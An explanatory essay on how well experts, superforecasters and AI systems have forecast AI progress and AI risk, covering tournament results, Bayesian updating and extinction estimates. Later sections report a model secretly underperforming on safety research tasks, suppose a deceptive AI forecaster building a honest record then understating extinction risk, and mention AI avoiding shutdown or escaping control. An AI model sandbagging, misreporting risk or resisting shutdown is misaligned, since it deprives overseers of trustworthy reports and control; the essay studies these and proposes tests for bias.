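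Experts also expected faster progress in clean technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

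Individuals in both groups were less accurate than a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still showed no advantage over the rule. The choice of questions favored the rule somewhat, because many were about quantities that change slowly.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Institute's follow-up, known as LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In October 2026 a member of the panel compared its forecasts, and several others, with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes these examples:

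| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
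| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By one estimate that Todd cites, events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. But even *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

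Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so this was not a full scoring of the panel. Medians also don't show which individuals were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, although the median forecast was low. The Institute plans to find out what the most accurate forecasters on such questions believe about other subjects.

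The experts' lead over superforecasters also has exceptions. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and calls that estimate "woefully off".

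Superforecasters came closer than experts or the public to predicting AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment reports that they expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than the other two groups did. AI drew level with them in July 2026. The question may still be open because AI had to beat them, not just match them, but the later dates already look too cautious. Bastani and colleagues' trend line did better than any of the three groups, missing the date of parity by only four months.

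By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey on when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

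Even these forecasts quickly became outdated. In the same survey, all three groups' median forecasts for the longest such task by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

Some LEAP questions will be hard to settle however good the records are. The Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. But it asked when over half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, so the answer depends on the panelists' opinions as well as the technology. Such questions are easy to misread. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected its description of another question that relied on panelists'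 judgement.

### How AI forecasters did on AI

According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. That forecast missed, with a Brier score of 0.90. Well-calibrated forecasters miss on one in twenty of their 5% forecasts, so this one miss can't show that AI forecasters are biased, but it does suggest that they had no special insight into AI progress.

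A better record should come from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), which stored several models' forecasts of AI test scores after April 2026 in a "time capsule". All the models forecast that scores would keep rising through 2026 and 2027, but by very different amounts. The forecasts differed most for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, when the AI taking it can use tools. They can be scored once the results are in.

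AI models can already predict the results of some small machine-learning experiments, but the industry's rate of progress also depends on investment, hardware and many discoveries that nobody has made yet.

An AI forecaster may underestimate the pace of AI progress for two reasons. Its training text mostly predates the latest advances, so it may start from an outdated trend unless it searches well. It may also have learned from short-term questions that things usually change more slowly than people think. Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that this rule could mislead human forecasters on longer-term questions.

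### Does AI defeat ordinary forecasting methods?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail. The best evidence is that the errors are usually in the same direction. A good forecaster will often be wrong, but should be too high about as often as too low. Forecasts of AI test scores from 2022, 2025 and early 2026 were mostly too low, even though the later forecasters knew about the earlier misses.

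Bad luck is also a less plausible explanation for missed forecasts about AI than for those about sport or politics. Astral Codex Ten suggests that some questions about AI's future may involve almost no inherent randomness, because someone who understood the technology and economics well enough could nearly work out the answer. If so, the misses came from poor understanding, which better methods could in principle correct.

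Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. One good argument for their view is that many of the misses have a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, which made those forecasts too low together. Because such misses are not independent, fifty of them should count as closer to one error than to fifty.

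Test scores also make small errors in timing look large. They tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Suppose the odds of a correct answer become four times higher every six months. A score of 20% then becomes 50% after six months and 80% after a year. A forecaster who expected the same rise to start six months later than it did would be 30 points too low at the end of the year, although their forecast was almost right. Measuring the error in months would be fairer.

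The strongest counterexample is a late-2024 survey of 421 people, mostly readers of the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual outcomes.

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
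| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These people expected very large gains and mostly got them right. But half of them thought that machines would do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030, so they were likely to do well in a year of fast progress and might have done badly in a slow one. Those who gave the earliest dates were no more accurate than the rest, which is some evidence that the group's accuracy wasn't just lucky optimism.

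They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point, but even tripling the correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But Todd points out that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

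The ordinary method of extending a trend has predicted AI test results quite well, while assuming slow change has worked badly. Neither method would have predicted revenue correctly, because revenue growth sped up. The misses are good evidence that many forecasters put too little weight on fast progress, but weak evidence about how they would do on questions about governments, public opinion or extinction.

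Another common fault, giving ranges that are too narrow, can be seen before the answers are known. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them, even though anyone could have guaranteed being right by answering "0 to 100%".

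### Why waiting hardly helps with catastrophe

Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and another gives it 10%. Assume for simplicity that each thinks the risk is the same in all 74 years from 2027 to 2100. Their yearly estimates are then about 0.014% and 0.14%, so both are confident that there will be no catastrophe next year.

The first forecaster gives all 74 years a 99% chance of passing quietly, and the second gives 90%. After *t* quiet years, the odds that the first forecaster is right, relative to the second, have grown by a factor of

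(0.99 / 0.90)^(t/74).

One year without a catastrophe raises the odds that the more optimistic forecaster is right by about 0.13%, and ten such years raise them by about 1.3%. If you began by thinking the two forecasters were equally likely to be right, ten such years would raise your probability for the more optimistic one from 50% to 50.3%. Even if the whole period passed without a catastrophe, that probability would reach only 52%.

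The tournament's own forecasts give similar results. The median superforecaster gave a 0.73% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median expert gave 5%. If no such catastrophe happens by 2050, that would favour the superforecasters' number only slightly, because they gave that outcome a probability less than 5% higher than the experts did.

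Scoring can't settle which extinction forecast was better, because people can compare the scores only if they survive, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best. If humanity survives to 2100, the 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the 10% forecast gets 0.01, but a forecast of zero would beat both with a perfect score of 0.

Warning signs can distinguish between the two forecasters much faster. Suppose the first gives a 2% chance each year that an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause serious damage, and the second gives 6%. One such incident would favour the second forecaster by 3 to 1. Each year without one would favour the first by about 4%, more than thirty times the effect of a year without a catastrophe. But warning signs only help if the forecasters disagree about them and if they are evidence about the larger risk.

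### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the tournament's median forecasts of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. They define extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Some forecasters doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by then. Others doubted that it could kill nearly everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and the rest would defend themselves. Those who gave higher numbers answered that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, might want to stop people from shutting it down, and might need to succeed only once.

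Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the Institute asked forecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median extinction forecast for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters'.

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, and their early results haven't settled the disagreement about long-run risks. The Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views of those risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. But most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and participants' scores were close together, so the test could easily have missed a modest link between short-term accuracy and views of long-run risk.

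Results from reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, seem to favour the lower estimates. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting each other, which isn't evidence that they are right about AI. Hadshar notes that they are a small community who have often discussed forecasting together.

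Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey in which the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An Institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be affected less. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for the eightfold gap if it were stronger in one group than the other.

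The disagreement matters less for some decisions than one would expect from these numbers. When the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

### Looking for a question that would separate the camps

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in spring 2023 to find out what would change people's minds. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

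The participants also looked for proxy questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their forecasts as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the Institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or about 5%.

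It is hard to find a question that would do much better than this. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their forecast on average, because they would then have a reason to change it today. The worried participants and the sceptics therefore both expected their forecasts to stay the same on average. As the Institute puts it, if one question could bring people much closer together, they would already disagree less.

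Individual answers could still change a forecast a lot. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a worried participant starts with a forecast of 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of resolving Yes. A Yes would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a No would raise it to 29.7%. But many answers would change only one side's forecasts, because the questions that mattered most to the worried participants were usually about whether researchers could make AI safe, while the sceptics cared more about demonstrations of harm.

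Test scores and economic growth turned out to be weak proxies. Both groups already gave AI about a 90% chance of surpassing people at nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, such as whether AI would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. The median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. A sceptic can therefore accept the results of all the forecasts Todd scored and still put the risk of extinction at 0.12%, so those forecasts do little to settle the argument about extinction.

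The groups almost agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, by causing extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Nobody can check these forecasts either, but they suggest that the groups disagreed more about when such harm might happen than about whether it would.

Dangerous abilities are probably better proxies for risk than general test scores, and forecasters have underestimated both. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about AI and epidemics. Most of the experts expected AI to reach one critical threshold only after 2030, but it did so in early 2025. The participants also estimated that recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Unlike the forecast about the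 threshold, this estimate would take many years of data on epidemics to check.

A practical weakness of questions about dangerous abilities is that AI companies often supply the answers. Epoch AI's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. But OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks during the year, so the question about persuasion never got an answer. An important proxy would be safer if an outside group ran the test and fixed the method in advance.

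### Using AI to estimate AI risk

Estimates of long-term risk often multiply together the judged probabilities of several steps. Hadshar cites one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, about AI systems that can plan and pursue their own goals. Each probability in his estimate assumes that the earlier steps happen.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
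| There are strong incentives to use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that seek power in unintended ways | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and cause very great damage | 65% |
| All four | about 14% |

An AI forecaster could estimate each step separately in a few minutes, then repeat the estimates with different evidence or definitions. This would be easier to examine than a single number because readers could see which step caused a disagreement. The first two steps are also fairly similar to questions about AI progress, on which the AI will eventually have a track record.

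However, small errors in the individual estimates multiply. Adding 10 percentage points to each of Carlsmith's four estimates would raise the total to 25%, and subtracting 10 from each would reduce it to 6%. Running the AI a thousand times wouldn't remove an error that appeared in every run. The third step is probably the most important and the hardest to settle, because people may disagree about whether an AI's goals are safe even after they have built it.

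### A witness with an interest

An AI that forecasts AI risk is judging systems like itself and the company that made it. Its training text includes a lot of argument about AI, so it may repeat the most common estimate there. Its developer may have trained it to sound reassuring or neutral. Astral Codex Ten raises the concern that, without careful planning, AI systems will simply hold the opinions of the companies that make them. A model might also have aims of its own that would be easier to pursue if people thought the risk was low.

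In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research tasks. That is a reason to test AI forecasts of AI risk for bias, but none of the evidence here shows that they are biased.

Human forecasters also have interests, such as company leaders who may be predicting rapid progress to raise money. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 project, helped recruit its worried participants. But readers can look up a person's job and friends and make some allowance for them, which is much harder to do with an AI's training.

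One test for favouritism would use models from two rival companies. A researcher could ask both models hundreds of questions that will resolve within a year, about how likely the same kind of safety incident is at each company. If both models rate company A as riskier, it may actually be riskier. If each model rates its developer's rival as riskier, at least one of them is wrong, and favouritism is a plausible reason. The outcomes would help show which model was wrong.

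Another test would keep the question the same but change its stated purpose. The researcher could tell the model in half of the runs that a regulator will use the forecast to decide whether to restrict AI, and in the other half that the forecast is for a history archive. The purpose shouldn't affect the probability of most events that resolve within weeks. Suppose the forecasts differ by 3 points on average over 200 questions, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The standard error is then about 1 point, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

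These tests would catch an accidental bias more easily than a deliberate one. A deceptive model could forecast honestly whenever it expected someone to check the answer, build an excellent record, and then put the risk of extinction at 1% when its actual estimate was 10%. Short-term accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of honesty on this subject than on most others. Comparing models with different developers and training would help, unless they share a bias.

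### When is it reasonable to reject a forecast?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander set aside the two AI systems' forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US-China treaty to slow down AI, because he thought AI forecasters probably weren't good at such questions. He added that AI experts, including safety advocates, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters in the past. He also admitted that setting the forecasts aside was "a bad look" in an essay about how other people will fail to trust AI forecasters enough.

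His second reason is weaker than it sounds. Experts did better than superforecasters mainly at predicting how quickly the technology would improve, and superforecasters have been catching up even there. A treaty depends on two governments, and superforecasters became known for forecasting international politics. New arms treaties between rivals are also rare, so a low forecast isn't surprising.

The misses on AI progress could matter if fast progress frightens governments into cooperating, because a forecaster who expects slow progress would then give the treaty too low a chance. Alexander could check this by asking the same systems to assume that AI advances as quickly as he expects. If the forecast rises from 2% to 15%, the disagreement is mainly about the speed of AI progress, and time will settle it. If it rises only to 3%, the disagreement is mainly about politics, and the systems' mistakes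 about test scores explain little of it.

Doubting a forecast also doesn't justify replacing it with whatever number one prefers. If AI forecasters had a record on similar questions, and events they gave a 2% chance had happened 6% of the time, it would be reasonable to correct the forecast to 6%, but not to 40%. Without a record, the forecast deserves less weight, but so does the opinion of someone whose movement has put its money and energy into the treaty. It would help to decide which kinds of question to ignore AI forecasts on before seeing them, because someone who would have welcomed a forecast of 40% has no good reason to dismiss one of 2% from the same system.

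Alexander could also have accepted the forecasts and kept supporting the campaign. The campaign's value depends on how much it raises the chance of a treaty, which the AI systems weren't asked about. If it raises the chance from 0.5% to 2%, it may be well worth supporting for someone who believes the treaty would prevent a disaster. A forecast of 2% would then be correct and would already include the campaign's effect.

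The disagreement can be tested before there is a treaty. Suppose two people forecast whether the two governments will open formal talks on checking data centres within two years. One believes the AI and gives a 5% chance, while the other supports the campaign and gives 30%. If the talks begin, the odds shift by 6 to 1 in the supporter's favour. If they don't, the odds shift by about 1.4 to 1 in the AI's favour, which is still a larger shift than 74 years without a catastrophe would produce between a 1% forecast of catastrophe and a 10% one.
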